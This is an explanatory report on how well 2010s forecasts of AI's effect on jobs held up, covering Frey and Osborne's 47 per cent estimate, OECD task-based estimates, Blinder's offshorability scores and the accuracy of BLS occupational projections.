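# How well past forecasts of AI's economic impact held up

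## What an economic-impact forecast claims and how to score it

Forecasts of the economic impact of artificial intelligence (AI) are predictions of how the technology will affect jobs, pay, prices and output. Researchers, engineers, consultancies, company executives and government statisticians made many of them in the 2010s, when computers improved greatly at recognising images, translating text and steering vehicles. Many named dates between 2020 and 2030. The best-known estimate, that 47 per cent of US jobs were at risk of automation, covered the period to about 2030, and in 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton gave a bleak outlook for radiologists' jobs over the next five to ten years. By December 2026 Hinton's ten years have run out and most of the longer period has passed. That is enough time to judge how well such forecasts held up and, where they failed, which step in the reasoning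 went wrong.

### From capability to outcome

A capability forecast predicts when a machine will be able to do a task, whether or not anyone uses it. An impact forecast predicts a measured economic outcome, such as employment, pay, prices or output. Readers often confuse the two, although several steps lie between them. In *Position*, a paper on predicting AI's effect on labour, Lee (2026) separates capability, adoption, changes in workflow and aggregate effects, and warns that "capability does not imply adoption".

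A machine must first do the task at an acceptable quality and cost. Firms must then use it in their work, which depends on its price, the data they hold, the rules they face, what managers believe and what staff will accept. Using it changes the mix of tasks within a job, and workers may move to other tasks or to checking the machine's output. Employment, pay and labour productivity (output per hour worked) are affected last, and they also depend on many other things.

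A forecast can be right that a technology will work and be adopted, but wrong about its effect on jobs. Robot vacuum cleaners went on sale in 2002, and they worked and households bought them. But the number of maids and housekeepers fell by only 0.3 per cent between 2008 and 2018, according to a 2022 article by Michael Handel for the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), which counts jobs by occupation and projects them ten years ahead. Handel also cites research on lawyers, who spend about 4 per cent of their billed hours on document review, the only one of their tasks that the researchers thought strongly open to automation. If software took over all of it, about 96 per cent of the hours would remain.

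Much of the literature measures exposure, the share of an occupation's tasks that a technology could do or speed up. Exposure is near the capability end of the chain, while displacement, people's loss of work to machines, is near the other end.

### Why saving labour need not cut jobs

Even someone who correctly foresaw adoption, and the labour it would save, could get the direction of employment wrong. Cheaper production lowers prices, and lower prices raise sales. Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, sets out a simple model of this. Let A be output per worker. If labour is the only cost and competition keeps the price p at cost, then p equals the wage divided by A. Firms hire as many workers as they need to make what customers buy at that price:

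L = D(p) / A

Here L is employment and D(p) is the quantity customers demand. The key parameter is demand elasticity, e, which is the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by one per cent.

Suppose a new tool cuts the labour needed for each unit by 30 per cent. The price falls to 0.7 of its old level, and sales grow by a factor of 0.7^(−e). Because each unit now takes 0.7 times as much labour, employment changes by a factor of 0.7 × 0.7^(−e) = 0.7^(1−e).

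| Demand elasticity | Change in sales | Change in employment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +20% | −16% |
| 1 | +43% | none |
| 1.5 | +71% | +20% |

The same machine can therefore destroy jobs in one market and create them in another, or do both in the same market at different times. Bessen's estimates, which he calls very rough, put the elasticity of demand for cotton cloth at 2.13 in 1810 and 0.02 in 1995. For steel it fell from 3.49 in 1860 to 0.16 in 1982, and for cars from 6.77 in 1910 to 0.15 in 2007. By the formula, a 30 per cent saving of labour would have raised employment in cotton by about half in 1810 and cut it by nearly 30 per cent in 1995. Bessen's explanation is that early price cuts reach many people who could not afford the product before, while later ones reach people who already have enough of it.

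The formula makes strong assumptions: wages, incomes and product quality stay the same, firms pass the whole saving on to customers, and the elasticity stays constant as the price falls. If labour makes up only half of the cost, and the other half does not change, the price falls by 15 per cent instead of 30. Employment then drops by 11 per cent at an elasticity of 1.5, and the elasticity must be about 2.2 to keep the number of jobs level. The example also assumes a generous saving. Cutting labour per unit by 30 per cent means raising output per worker by 43 per cent, whereas the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives gains of 15 to 30 per cent for most experiments in real workplaces, and those gains are for single tasks.

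Bessen's model also assumes that the technology makes workers more productive and does not replace them outright. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) states the same condition explicitly, saying that cheaper work expands an occupation only if demand is elastic and human skill is hard to substitute. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) simulates a labour market in which AI can fill whole positions. Unemployment rose by 7.2 percentage points at an elasticity of 1.5, where the formula gives job growth, and by less than one point at elasticities of 4 and 8. At 1.5, reduced hiring accounted for more of the loss than layoffs did.

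### What makes a forecast scorable

A reader can score a forecast only if it gives a quantity, a place, a date and a probability, and if someone publishes the quantity afterwards. Forecasts of the 2010s often lack at least one of these. After a start-up demonstrated a hamburger-making machine in 2012, some writers thought that fast-food employment could fall by 25 to 50 per cent by about 2030. This forecast gives a quantity and a date, but it has "could" instead of a probability, so it would not be wrong if employment did not fall.

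When forecasters do give probabilities, Lee recommends scoring them with rules such as the Brier score, which squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gave 90 per cent to an event that never happened scores 0.81, and one who gave it 60 per cent scores 0.36. Saying 50 per cent scores 0.25 whatever happens, which is better than being confident and wrong. If a forecast is a single number, one can measure only the size and direction of its error.

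"At risk" statements are harder to score. A German government research institute publishes an online tool that rates the automation potential of occupations, and it puts tax clerks at 100 per cent. *Beliefs about Bots* (2025), which used these ratings in an experiment with employers, cautions that they measure technical feasibility and do not predict job loss. The rating could therefore be correct even if every tax clerk still has a job in ten years. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) similarly criticises several well-known risk studies for leaving out cost, regulation and social acceptance. A reader can test such a score indirectly by checking whether high-scoring occupations later shrank more than others, but the scorer may never have claimed that they would.

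A forecast's score also depends on when it is checked. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) argues that job losses from a new technology show up before job creation does. If so, an early check makes pessimistic job forecasts look more accurate than a later one would.

### Outcome, trend and counterfactual

The simplest way to score a forecast is to compare it with the actual outcome. The forecast should also be more accurate than trend extrapolation, which continues the past rate of change and needs no theory of technology. Handel's figures allow both comparisons for occupations that writers on automation had used as examples.

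| Occupation | Past trend, 1999–2009 | BLS projection, 2008–18 | Outcome, 2008–18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer programmers | −30.4% | −2.9% | −41.3% |
| Personal financial advisers | +86.9% | +30.1% | +30.4% |
| Freight and stock labourers | +4.9% | −0.8% | +27.5% |
| All the listed occupations | +8.5% | +7.8% | +7.5% |

For programmers, the old trend would have missed by 11 percentage points, while the official projection missed by 38. For financial advisers, the trend would have missed by 56 points and the projection was almost exact, even though automated advice services had existed since the early 2000s. Both methods missed the boom in warehouse and freight work. The close match in the bottom row is partly luck, because two errors largely cancelled. The occupations that Handel linked mainly to new AI and robots grew by 13.9 per cent against a projected 8.7, while those that older computing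 had already affected grew by 2.7 per cent against a projected 7.1.

The third standard is the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the technology. A forecast that AI will destroy jobs is a claim about the difference AI makes, so a job count alone cannot settle it. Telemarketing jobs fell by 51 per cent between 2008 and 2018, but BLS researchers attributed most of the decline to "do not call" registries and caller ID, so the fall does not by itself confirm a forecast that automation would eliminate those jobs. Customer service jobs grew by 32 per cent over the same years, and might have grown faster if firms had not been moving more of that work abroad. Researchers cannot observe the counterfactual directly, so they estimate it by comparing workers or firms that a technology affected to different degrees. Lee cautions that firms adopt AI where they expect it to be profitable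 and that labour shortages can drive adoption, so a correlation between AI use and employment may reflect causation in either direction.

### Where the US job figures come from

Most American checks rely on BLS data, which comes in more than one series. The Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics combine six half-yearly rounds of employers' answers from a sample of about 1.1 million establishments, so a sudden fall in an occupation's employment takes time to show fully. This survey leaves out the self-employed and employees of private households, but BLS adds the self-employed and some other groups for its ten-year projections. The Current Population Survey is a household survey that classifies people by their main job.

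Mixing these series can create a false drop in employment. The employer survey shows 887,900 maids and housekeepers in 2009, and the projections series shows 1,498,200 in 2008. Joining the two would imply that 41 per cent of the jobs were lost in a year, but the gap arises mainly because only the projections series counts the self-employed. The trend column in the table above has a milder form of this problem, since it comes from the employer survey and the other columns do not.

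Changes in occupation codes also make it harder to compare employment figures over time. According to the handbook for the Bureau of Labor Statistics' (BLS) *Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics* (OEWS), the survey moved to new codes between 2010 and 2012 and again between 2019 and 2021, using hybrid codes during each transition. It also replaced 21 detailed occupations with broader groups in 2017 and changed its estimation method in 2021. The household survey changed codes in January 2011, when BLS redefined many occupations, sometimes without changing their titles. Figures for the same job title in different years may therefore cover different groups of workers. The California Employment Development Department's *OEWS Wages* page discourages comparing OEWS data over time. Most researchers are less strict, but the advice is a good reason to distrust small changes.

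The number of jobs a forecast counts as threatened also depends on how broadly it defines the occupation. Some estimates of the threat from self-driving lorries counted three million jobs, a total that included delivery and sales drivers. The narrower occupational code for heavy and tractor-trailer drivers covered 1.7 million.

### An earlier case: offshoring

Before the current wave of AI, economists had a similar argument about offshoring, the movement of jobs to other countries. Blinder (2007), in *How Many U.S. Jobs Might Be Offshorable?*, scored 817 occupations from 0 to 100 for offshorability. He and an assistant read the entries in O*NET, a US government database of each occupation's tasks, skills and conditions, and asked whether a worker had to be at a particular place in the United States. If not, they asked whether the worker had to be near colleagues and whether the whole work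 unit had to stay in the country. Data entry and programming scored 100, and child care scored 0.

Occupations that Blinder scored at 51 or more held 22.2 per cent of jobs in 2004. Lowering the cutoff to 37 raised the share to 25.6 per cent, and lowering it to 26 raised it to 29.0 per cent, or 37.8 million jobs. Blinder called these jobs "potentially offshorable" within "a decade or two". The range of 22 to 29 per cent reflects his choice of cutoff and is not a margin of error. He acknowledged that the scores were a matter of judgement. A human resources professional who rated the occupations independently agreed with him on whether the work could move at all for 587 of 799 occupations. For the occupations that both scored, the rank correlation was only 0.38.

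Blinder stated that he made no estimate of how many jobs would actually move abroad. He contrasted his figure with a prediction by the consultancy Forrester Research that 3.4 million US service jobs would move abroad by 2015. Forrester's prediction gives a quantity, a place and a date, but it is hard to check without a count of the jobs that have moved, and Blinder noted that no one really knew how many had moved so far.

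His scores did have one testable implication. They were almost uncorrelated with the job growth that BLS projected for 2004–14, and Blinder suggested that highly offshorable occupations might grow more slowly than BLS expected. *Overboard on Offshore Fears* (Ozimek, 2019) matched the scores to census survey data for 414 occupations and found no relation between score and job growth over the following decade, with or without weighting occupations by size. At the time, Ozimek worked for Upwork, an online freelance marketplace that had a stake in the spread of remote work. The share of employed people working at home did rise, from 3.3 per cent in 2000 to 5.2 per cent in 2017, and over the last decade of that period it rose most in the occupations that Blinder had rated most offshorable.

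Blinder thus identified fairly well which work people could do remotely. Many of his readers wrongly inferred that employers would hire people abroad to do it, a conclusion he had partly disowned. In *Telemigration and Development*, Baldwin and Dingel suggest one reason the inference failed. Offshore work is a form of trade in services, which starts from a modest base, and standard trade models predict that modest falls in barriers will produce modest increases in trade.

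Ozimek's check does not show that offshoring cost no jobs, because the exposed occupations might have grown faster than the rest without offshoring. The forecast period of "a decade or two" also still had years left in 2019. And an average over 414 occupations can hide large losses in a few. Programmers, who had the highest score, lost two-fifths of their jobs between 2008 and 2018, and BLS researchers attributed most of the further decline they projected to offshoring. A job count also misses effects on pay. The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank, argued that the availability of workers abroad could hold down wages even if no job moved. Blinder had found that the most offshorable jobs paid about 14 per cent less in 2004 than others with similar education. But *Alternative Measures of Offshorability* (Blinder and Krueger, 2009), which used a later household survey, also rated about a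 quarter of US jobs offshorable and found no systematic effect on wages or on the chance of a layoff.

### Which forecasts people remember

Failed forecasts are easier to recall than accurate ones, so a history built from well-known quotations will make forecasters look worse than they were. Hinton's remark about radiologists, for example, is far better known than the BLS projection for financial advisers, which was right to within half a percentage point. Choosing examples selectively can also distort the case for alarm. Writers on automation chose the occupations in Handel's list because they seemed vulnerable, but together these grew by 7.5 per cent between 2008 and 2018, slightly faster than the 6.6 per cent for all US jobs. The best protection against such bias is to score complete sets, such as every occupation in a round of projections or every answer to a survey. A single famous forecast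 can show how a line of reasoning failed, but it is poor evidence of how often forecasts fail.

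## The 47 per cent estimate and other occupation risk scores

*The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013) gave each of 702 US occupations a probability of "computerisation", meaning automation by computer-controlled equipment. The 47 per cent figure is based on these scores, which later researchers could compare with what happened to each occupation. Frey studies technology and work at the University of Oxford, and Osborne studies machine learning there. Their working paper had more than 4,100 citations by August 2019, and consultancies, banks and government departments applied its scores to job counts in many other countries.

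### How Frey and Osborne reached 47 per cent

Economists had usually assumed that computers could replace people only in routine tasks, which follow explicit rules. Frey and Osborne argued that machine learning had removed this limit. Given enough data, they thought, engineers could automate almost any task outside three "bottlenecks": perception and manipulation (such as handling irregular objects in a cluttered room), creative intelligence, and social intelligence (such as negotiating and caring for people). They thought computers were unlikely to take over complex work of these kinds within a decade or two.

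They then had to work out which occupations depended on such work. With a group of machine-learning researchers, and drawing on a workshop at Oxford's engineering department, they hand-labelled the 70 occupations they felt most sure about. They read each job's description in O*NET and gave it a 1 if they judged that state-of-the-art equipment could do all of its tasks, assuming enough data was available, and a 0 if not. They labelled 37 occupations as automatable, including cashiers, taxi drivers, fast-food cooks, and accountants and auditors. The other 33 included surgeons, waiters, plumbers and childcare workers.

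Next they chose nine O*NET variables to represent the bottlenecks. Finger dexterity, manual dexterity and work in cramped spaces represent perception and manipulation. Originality and knowledge of the fine arts represent creative intelligence. Social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion and caring for others represent social intelligence. O*NET rates most of these by level. For manual dexterity, screwing in a light bulb is low, packing oranges quickly is medium and open-heart surgery is high.

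To extend the 70 labels to all 702 occupations, Frey and Osborne used a Gaussian process classifier. Let x be an occupation's nine O*NET values and f(x) a hidden score for how automatable it is. The classifier turns this score into a probability:

P(automatable) = 1 / (1 + e^(−f(x)))

A hidden score of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and a score of about 0.85 gives 0.7. A Gaussian process treats f as an unknown smooth function, whereas an ordinary logistic regression would treat it as a weighted sum of the nine values. It assumes that occupations with similar values of x have similar scores, so the label of 1 for file clerks raises the probability for occupations that resemble file clerks on the nine variables. For an occupation unlike any of the 70, the probability moves towards 0.5. Frey and Osborne recalculated the probabilities for the 70 occupations in the same way, because they accepted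 that some of their labels might be wrong.

Frey and Osborne tested the classifier by fitting it to half of the labels and predicting the other half, over 100 random splits. Given one automatable and one non-automatable occupation chosen at random, the classifier ranked the automatable one higher about 89 per cent of the time, compared with 83 per cent for the linear version. This shows that the labels were consistent with the nine variables, but not that they were correct, because the same people had supplied the labels used for both fitting and testing.

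Frey and Osborne called a probability above 0.7 high risk and one below 0.3 low risk. They counted everyone who worked in each occupation in 2010, which put 47 per cent of employment at high risk, 19 per cent at medium risk and 33 per cent at low risk. All of an occupation's workers are therefore included in the 47 per cent if its probability is 0.71, but none are if it is 0.69.

### Sensitivity to the cut-off and the labels

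In *Behind the headline number*, Coelli and Borland (2019) counted the workers at high risk again, using different cut-offs. They also fitted two simpler models, an ordinary logistic regression and an extended one with squared terms and interactions, to the same 70 labels and nine variables. The table gives the share of US employees at high risk in 2010. At Frey and Osborne's own cut-off, the share is 48.2 per cent rather than 47, probably because this count leaves out the self-employed.

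| Cut-off | Frey and Osborne's scores | Logistic regression | Extended regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64.2% | 57.5% | 56.8% |
| 0.7 | 48.2% | 53.9% | 55.0% |
| 0.9 | 31.2% | 37.6% | 51.2% |
| 0.95 | 16.7% | 30.5% | 46.5% |

The method gives no reason to choose a cutoff of 0.7 over 0.5 or 0.9, so a headline of "nearly two-thirds" or "under a third" would have been as well supported as "nearly half".

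Most occupations have probabilities close to 0 or 1, with few in between. Frey and Osborne interpreted this as two waves of automation with a "technological plateau" between them. Coelli and Borland think the pattern is much more likely to be an artefact. A logistic model trained on a nearly even split of yes and no labels tends to push its predictions towards 0 or 1.

A better cut-off would not correct errors in the labels. O*NET lists 17 tasks for accountants and auditors, including interviewing workers, conferring with company officials and developing accounting systems. Coelli and Borland find it hard to see how experts could have judged all of them automatable. They also object to the assumption that data would be available, since collecting it is part of many jobs. Of the 13 professional and technical occupations labelled automatable, 12 have average or above-average O*NET ratings for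 getting information.

The scores are also high for much physical work, which contradicts the theory behind them. If difficult manual work holds back automation, occupations that need more dexterity should have lower probabilities. But in Frey and Osborne's results, manual dexterity averages 36 on a scale of 0 to 100 in high-risk occupations and 22 in low-risk ones. Coelli and Borland found that all three variables for perception and manipulation rose with the predicted probability, although they had no clear relation to the label among the 70 labelled occupations. They suspect the labels more than the statistical method, because the problem remained when they used simpler models. Bus drivers, sewing machine operators and sheet metal workers had all been labelled automatable.

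### From 47 to 9 per cent

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, commissioned *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* from Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016). They argued against treating a whole occupation as a single unit, because people with the same job title do different things and even high-risk occupations contain tasks that are hard to automate, such as dealing with people face to face.

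Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016) used data from PIAAC, an international survey of adult skills in which workers report the tasks they do. They estimated how US workers' tasks were related to Frey and Osborne's automation probabilities for their occupations, then used this relation to calculate a probability for each worker. A sales assistant who spent the day advising customers could therefore get a lower probability than one who mostly worked a till. On this basis, they estimated that 9 per cent of US jobs were automatable. The average for the 21 countries studied was also 9 per cent, with a range from 6 per cent in Korea to 12 per cent in Austria.

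Coelli and Borland also doubt the 9 per cent figure. The survey data sorts workers into only 39 broad occupation groups and covers a fixed list of tasks. They argue that the drop from 47 to 9 per cent comes mainly from this coarseness rather than from real differences between workers in the same occupation. Suppose half the workers in a broad group are in occupations with a probability of 0.95 and the other half are in occupations with a probability of 0.05. If the survey data doesn't distinguish between them, they all get about 0.5, and nobody is above a cut-off of 0.7. Any errors in the original 70 labels also affect the 9 per cent figure, because Arntz and her colleagues started from Frey and Osborne's probabilities.

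In their 2023 reappraisal, *Generative AI and the Future of Work*, Frey and Osborne criticise estimates based on the fraction of tasks that machines can do, because firms often automate work by reorganising it. The lamplighter's job disappeared even though nobody built a robot to carry a ladder and climb lampposts. Counting the lamplighter's tasks that a machine could copy would have suggested that the job was safe. This is a fair objection to low estimates, but it doesn't help predict which of today's jobs firms will be able to reorganise.

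Nedelkoska and Quintini (2018), in *Automation, skills use and training*, used the same survey with finer occupational categories and variables closer to the original bottlenecks. They put 14 per cent of jobs at high risk on average across countries, and the OECD gives 10 per cent as the corresponding US figure. The US estimates of 47, 10 and 9 per cent all go back to the same expert judgements about what machines could do, and they differ because researchers handled occupations and survey data differently.

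### Employment after 2013

Coelli and Borland also compared Frey and Osborne's scores with US employment from 2013 to 2018. Employment in high-risk occupations grew by about 7.4 per cent and in the rest by 10.9 per cent, a gap that could have arisen by chance (p = 0.15). The relation was clearer when they used the full range of probabilities instead of the 0.7 cut-off. Occupations with a probability of 1 grew by 6.6 percentage points less than those with a probability of 0, but the scores explained only 2.4 per cent of the variation in growth.

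The scores also did no better than an older, simpler method. Since the early 2000s, economists have sorted occupations by whether their work is routine or non-routine and cognitive or manual. Once the model included those four groups, the difference linked to Frey and Osborne's scores shrank from 6.6 points to 2.7, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The four groups alone explained 8.2 per cent of the variation. Coelli and Borland reached the same conclusion with an index of routine tasks, and again for 2010 to 2018.

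Their results for the four groups show where the scores went wrong.

| Occupation group | Jobs at high risk, 2013 | Employment growth, 2013–18 |
|---|---|---|
| Non-routine cognitive (managers, professionals, technicians) | 12% | 12% |
| Routine cognitive (office and sales) | 81% | 1% |
| Routine manual (production workers, machine and vehicle operators) | 61% | 11% |
| Non-routine manual (food, cleaning, protective and personal services) | 49% | 12% |

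The scores were roughly right about office and sales work, where employment hardly grew. But the older method already classed that work as vulnerable, and Frey and Osborne largely reproduced its classification. They labelled 70 occupations by hand, and marked 19 of the 20 routine ones as automatable. Their scores differed most from the older method in non-routine manual work. They put about half of it at high risk, but employment there grew as fast as among managers and professionals. For example, they rated personal care aides as high-risk, and the number of aides rose from 1.14 million to over 2 million in five years.

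This test covers only five years of a twenty-year period, and the economy was growing throughout those five years. Like any comparison of job counts, it also can't show how many jobs there would have been without automation.

*Oops*, published in 2022 by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a US think tank that favours faster automation, extended the comparison to the end of 2021. ITIF pointed out that the US economy had added 16 million jobs since 2013. Employment of insurance underwriters, which ITIF named as the highest-risk occupation, had risen by 16.4 per cent, while employment of recreational therapists, the lowest-risk one, had fallen by 8.9 per cent. These two cases prove little, particularly as the pandemic disrupted in-person work. ITIF's figure for all the occupations is more useful. Higher risk went with weaker employment, but the correlation was 0.26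 in size, which accounts for about 7 per cent of the variation. ITIF also treated the 47 per cent as a prediction of job losses and declared it wrong with 11 of the 20 years still to run.

Risk scores look better in an international comparison. The OECD policy brief *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation?* (2021) draws on a working paper of the same title by Georgieff and Milanez (2021). They matched Nedelkoska and Quintini's scores to employment in 38 occupation groups in 21 countries from 2012 to 2019. Employment grew by 6 per cent in the riskier half of the groups and by 18 per cent in the other half. It fell in a few groups, including printing workers, metal and machinery workers, and some clerical staff. But food preparation assistants, who had the highest risk score, were the second-fastest-growing group.

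The 12-point gap is much wider than the one in Coelli and Borland's US data, but two things weaken it as evidence of forecasting skill. Nedelkoska and Quintini published their scores in 2018, when most of the test period was already over. The scores are also strongly correlated with education. In 2012, 74 per cent of workers with little education were in the riskier half of occupations, compared with 13 per cent of highly educated workers. Demand for skilled work could therefore have produced much of the same gap without any new automation.

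Across countries, the OECD found no relation between estimated automation risk and employment growth. Estimated risk ranged from 6.5 per cent of jobs in Norway to 34.6 per cent in Slovakia, and productivity appeared to grow faster in the countries at higher risk. The OECD suggests that automation may have lowered prices and raised demand, as in Bessen's model. If so, a risk score can identify occupations that will shrink relative to others without helping to predict the total number of jobs.

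### Unemployment records

Employment figures can also hide job losses. A firm may dismiss some workers and hire others with different skills for the same occupation, which leaves its headcount unchanged. Frank, Ahn and Moro (2025), in *AI exposure predicts unemployment risk*, therefore turned to monthly records from state unemployment insurance offices for 2010 to 2020. If U is the number of people from an occupation group who receive unemployment benefits in a given state and month, and E is the number in work, then:

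Unemployment risk = U / (U + E)

An occupation's risk of unemployment was only weakly correlated with its share of employment (−0.13). Among computing and mathematical workers in Nebraska, for example, the two rose together.

Frank and his colleagues tested a decade's worth of scores against this measure. Frey and Osborne's probabilities explained 0.1 per cent of the variation across occupations, states and months. The scores by Arntz and her colleagues explained the most, at 10.7 per cent. On average, one set of scores explained only 11 per cent of the variation in another.

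Combining the scores worked much better. A baseline model with education, skills, state, year and month explained 57.4 per cent of the variation in unemployment risk, and adding all the scores raised this to 75.5 per cent. Frank and colleagues conclude that each score captures a different part of exposure and that technology does contribute to unemployment. In the combined model, however, a higher Frey and Osborne score was associated with a lower risk of unemployment, other things being equal, so the model's success does not vindicate the 47 per cent estimate.

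There are also reasons to be cautious about the 18 points. The records identify only about two dozen broad occupation groups, and the baseline did not allow for lasting differences between them beyond skills and education. Construction workers, for instance, often claim benefits between projects, so a set of scores that happens to separate construction from health care will appear to explain some of those claims. One of the scores measures exposure to language models, which firms barely used before 2020. The researchers also chose the weights after the outcomes were known. The combination held up on data they had set aside, but they did not test it on later years, as a forecast would require. They acknowledge that they have not established causation. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026), a later analysis of such records, gives another reason for caution, since the risk it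 describes began to rise before ChatGPT, which many people would blame for it, was released.

### Technical potential or forecast

Growing employment does not refute Frey and Osborne's 47 per cent estimate, because it was what this report calls a capability forecast. They wrote in 2013 that they were estimating what computers could replace "from a technological capabilities point of view", and added: "We make no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated." They listed factors they had left out, including wages, the price of equipment, regulation and public resistance. They also set aside the possibility that automating some tasks would free workers for others.

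But other passages in the paper gave readers some reason to take it as a forecast of job losses. Frey and Osborne argued that "legal writing and truck driving will soon be automated". They described the probability scale as "a rough timeline" on which high-probability occupations "are likely to be substituted by computer capital relatively soon". They expected most workers in transport and logistics, and the bulk of office staff and production workers, to be replaced in the first wave.

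The "rough timeline" is also a mistake because the classifier estimates the probability that an occupation should be labelled 1, given the 70 existing labels, and that estimate contains no information about dates.

Frey and Osborne gave the period as "perhaps a decade or two". By the end of 2026 the first decade is over and far fewer than half of US jobs have disappeared, but the second decade runs to about 2033. The employment tests all stop by 2021, before generative AI, which produces text, images and code, came into wide use, so they cannot show whether high-risk occupations have fared worse since then.

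### The 2023 reappraisal

In their 2023 reappraisal, Frey and Osborne asked whether they had underestimated how much work machines could soon do. Their original scores had put journalists, scientists, software engineers, art directors and architects at low risk. They now thought generative AI had weakened the three bottlenecks to very different degrees.

AI's social intelligence had improved most, at least in remote interactions. In 2013 Frey and Osborne had noted that chatbots still failed to pass for people in conversation. Ten years later language models could hold a conversation and help write persuasive messages, and Frey and Osborne expected many occupations without in-person contact, such as telemarketers, travel agents and call centre operators, to "vanish". They thought that work built on long relationships and meeting in person would remain human, and might become more valuable.

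They saw a smaller change in creative work. They thought generative AI could recombine existing styles well enough to be commercially useful, but doubted it could produce real breakthroughs, whose goals nobody can specify in advance. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Generative AI has potential to disrupt labour markets*, a summary of the reappraisal, adds that creative professionals might face more competition and lower wages as content became easier to make. The 2013 scores could not show such an effect on pay.

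Perception and manipulation had changed least. Frey and Osborne accepted that AI might help machines recognise objects, but noted that companies had so far confined driverless vehicles to fairly structured places such as harbours, mines and warehouses, and that progress still depended on engineers simplifying the surroundings. This reverses much of the order they proposed in 2013, when they expected computers to take over driving and logistics in the first wave, and creative and social work only after a long slowdown.

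In their 2023 reappraisal, Frey and Osborne also suggested that language models might be close to their upper limit, because training data was running short, computing power might stop getting cheaper so quickly, and GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, had already cost more than $100 million to train. Later models have gone far beyond GPT-4, so this forecast was too pessimistic, whereas their 2013 forecast about driverless vehicles had been too optimistic.

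## Government projections of employment by occupation

Every year BLS projects employment ten years ahead for about 800 US occupations. Unlike the risk scores, each projection gives a number of jobs in a specific year, so anyone can check it against BLS's later job counts. Students, careers advisers and state governments use the projections to plan job training.

### How BLS makes a projection

BLS starts with the whole economy and works down to single occupations. Atalay (2020), in *How Accurate Are Long-Run Employment Projections?*, describes the steps. BLS first projects the population, the share of people who will work or look for work, and GDP. It then estimates how much consumers and foreign customers will buy from each industry, and how much labour the industry will need for each unit of output. Finally it divides each industry's jobs among occupations, using a table called the National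 Employment Matrix. For each occupation, BLS adds up the following product over all industries:

Jobs = industry output × labour per unit of output × occupation's share of the industry's jobs

In 2019, for example, ticket agents held 13.9 per cent of the jobs in scheduled air transport. Suppose the industry had 500,000 jobs and grew by 10 per cent, while the agents' share fell to 11 per cent. The number of agents would fall by 13 per cent, from 69,500 to 60,500, even though the industry grew.

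Most expectations about technology enter the projections through the last term. BLS first extends past trends in the shares. Its analysts then look for long-term changes that could raise or lower demand for each occupation in particular industries, and adjust the shares where they find convincing evidence.

Two assumptions limit what the projections can show about AI. In *Employment Projections* (2026), the release for 2025–35, BLS assumes full employment in the final year, so the size of the labour force determines the total number of jobs. If analysts expected AI to eliminate a million office jobs, the method would place those workers in other occupations. The projections therefore provide no evidence for or against mass unemployment. BLS also assumes that technology will advance about as fast as it has in the past. The agency writes that its methods would be "unlikely to yield reasonable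 results" if progress became much faster.

### The occupations in Handel's study

Total employment in the 27 supposedly vulnerable occupations in Handel's 2022 article for the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) grew 7.5 per cent from 2008 to 2018, close to the 7.8 per cent BLS had projected, but many of its projections for individual occupations were far off.

| Occupation | Change, 1999–2009 | Projected change, 2008–18 | Actual change, 2008–18 |
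|---|---|---|---|
| Computer programmers | −30.4% | −2.9% | −41.3% |
| Telemarketers | −36.6% | −11.1% | −50.9% |
| Reservation and ticket agents | −35.9% | +8.1% | −20.5% |
| Journalists | −19.6% | −6.3% | −28.3% |
| Customer service representatives | +22.7% | +17.7% | +32.0% |
| Fast-food and counter workers | +35.1% | +13.7% | +29.7% |
| Paralegals | +40.3% | +26.3% | +13.7% |
| Loan officers | +49.0% | +10.1% | −3.5% |

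Handel had comparable figures for 26 of the 27. The projections missed by 15 percentage points on average, and ten had the wrong direction. In eight of those ten, BLS expected growth and the occupation shrank. The misses add up to about 3.3 million jobs, but the total for the group was off by only about 100,000, because unexpected growth in warehouses, fast food and customer service made up for unexpected weakness in shops, landscaping and programming.

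The occupations in the first four rows of the table had all shrunk steeply in the decade before the projections. BLS projected that each decline would slow sharply or reverse, but all four continued. BLS was if anything more optimistic about telemarketers two years later. Atalay notes that in 2010 it projected 7 per cent growth over the next decade, but their number fell by almost half.

### Programmers and the change of codes

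Part of the fall in programming jobs could be due to the change in occupation codes, if BLS counted some people as programmers in 2008 but under another title, such as software developer, in 2018. Handel does not estimate how many jobs were reclassified.

His figures do allow a rough limit on how much of the job loss reclassification explains. The employer survey used a single set of codes from 1999 to 2009, and programming jobs fell by 30.4 per cent over those years, so a change of codes cannot explain the earlier decline. If the decline had continued at the same rate, about 130,000 jobs would have disappeared between 2008 and 2018. The recorded loss was 176,000, so reclassification would explain at most 46,000 of the lost jobs, or about a quarter. It could explain more if the underlying decline had slowed. Even a loss of 130,000 would have been more than ten times the 12,000 that BLS had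 projected.

The number of programmers in the projections series fell by 15 per cent, from 250,300 in 2018 to 213,900 in 2019, just as BLS moved the series to new occupation codes. Anyone who compares the two figures to measure AI's effect on programming risks counting reclassified jobs as lost jobs.

### Accuracy across all occupations

Handel examined a selected group of occupations, but other researchers have checked much larger sets. Atalay, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, compared the projections for 2010–20 with what had happened by 2019. He measured each occupation's share of the workforce, which removes the effect of errors in projected total employment. The projections explained 25.6 per cent of the variation in growth among occupations, compared with 16.3 per cent for the 2000–10 projections.

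Atalay ran the same test on two academic measures. Frey and Osborne's automation probabilities explained 18.5 per cent of the variation for 2010–19, and an average of two offshorability indices explained 6.5 per cent. Adding the automation probabilities to the BLS projections explained a further 8.3 per cent, bringing the total to about a third. The 18.5 per cent is much higher than the 2.4 per cent that Coelli and Borland found for 2013–18. Atalay used broader categories, such as one that combines therapists, nurses and veterinarians, which smooth out much of the erratic movement in small occupations. He also fitted the combination to outcomes he already knew. Still, his result suggests that BLS analysts allowed too little for automation in the 2010s.

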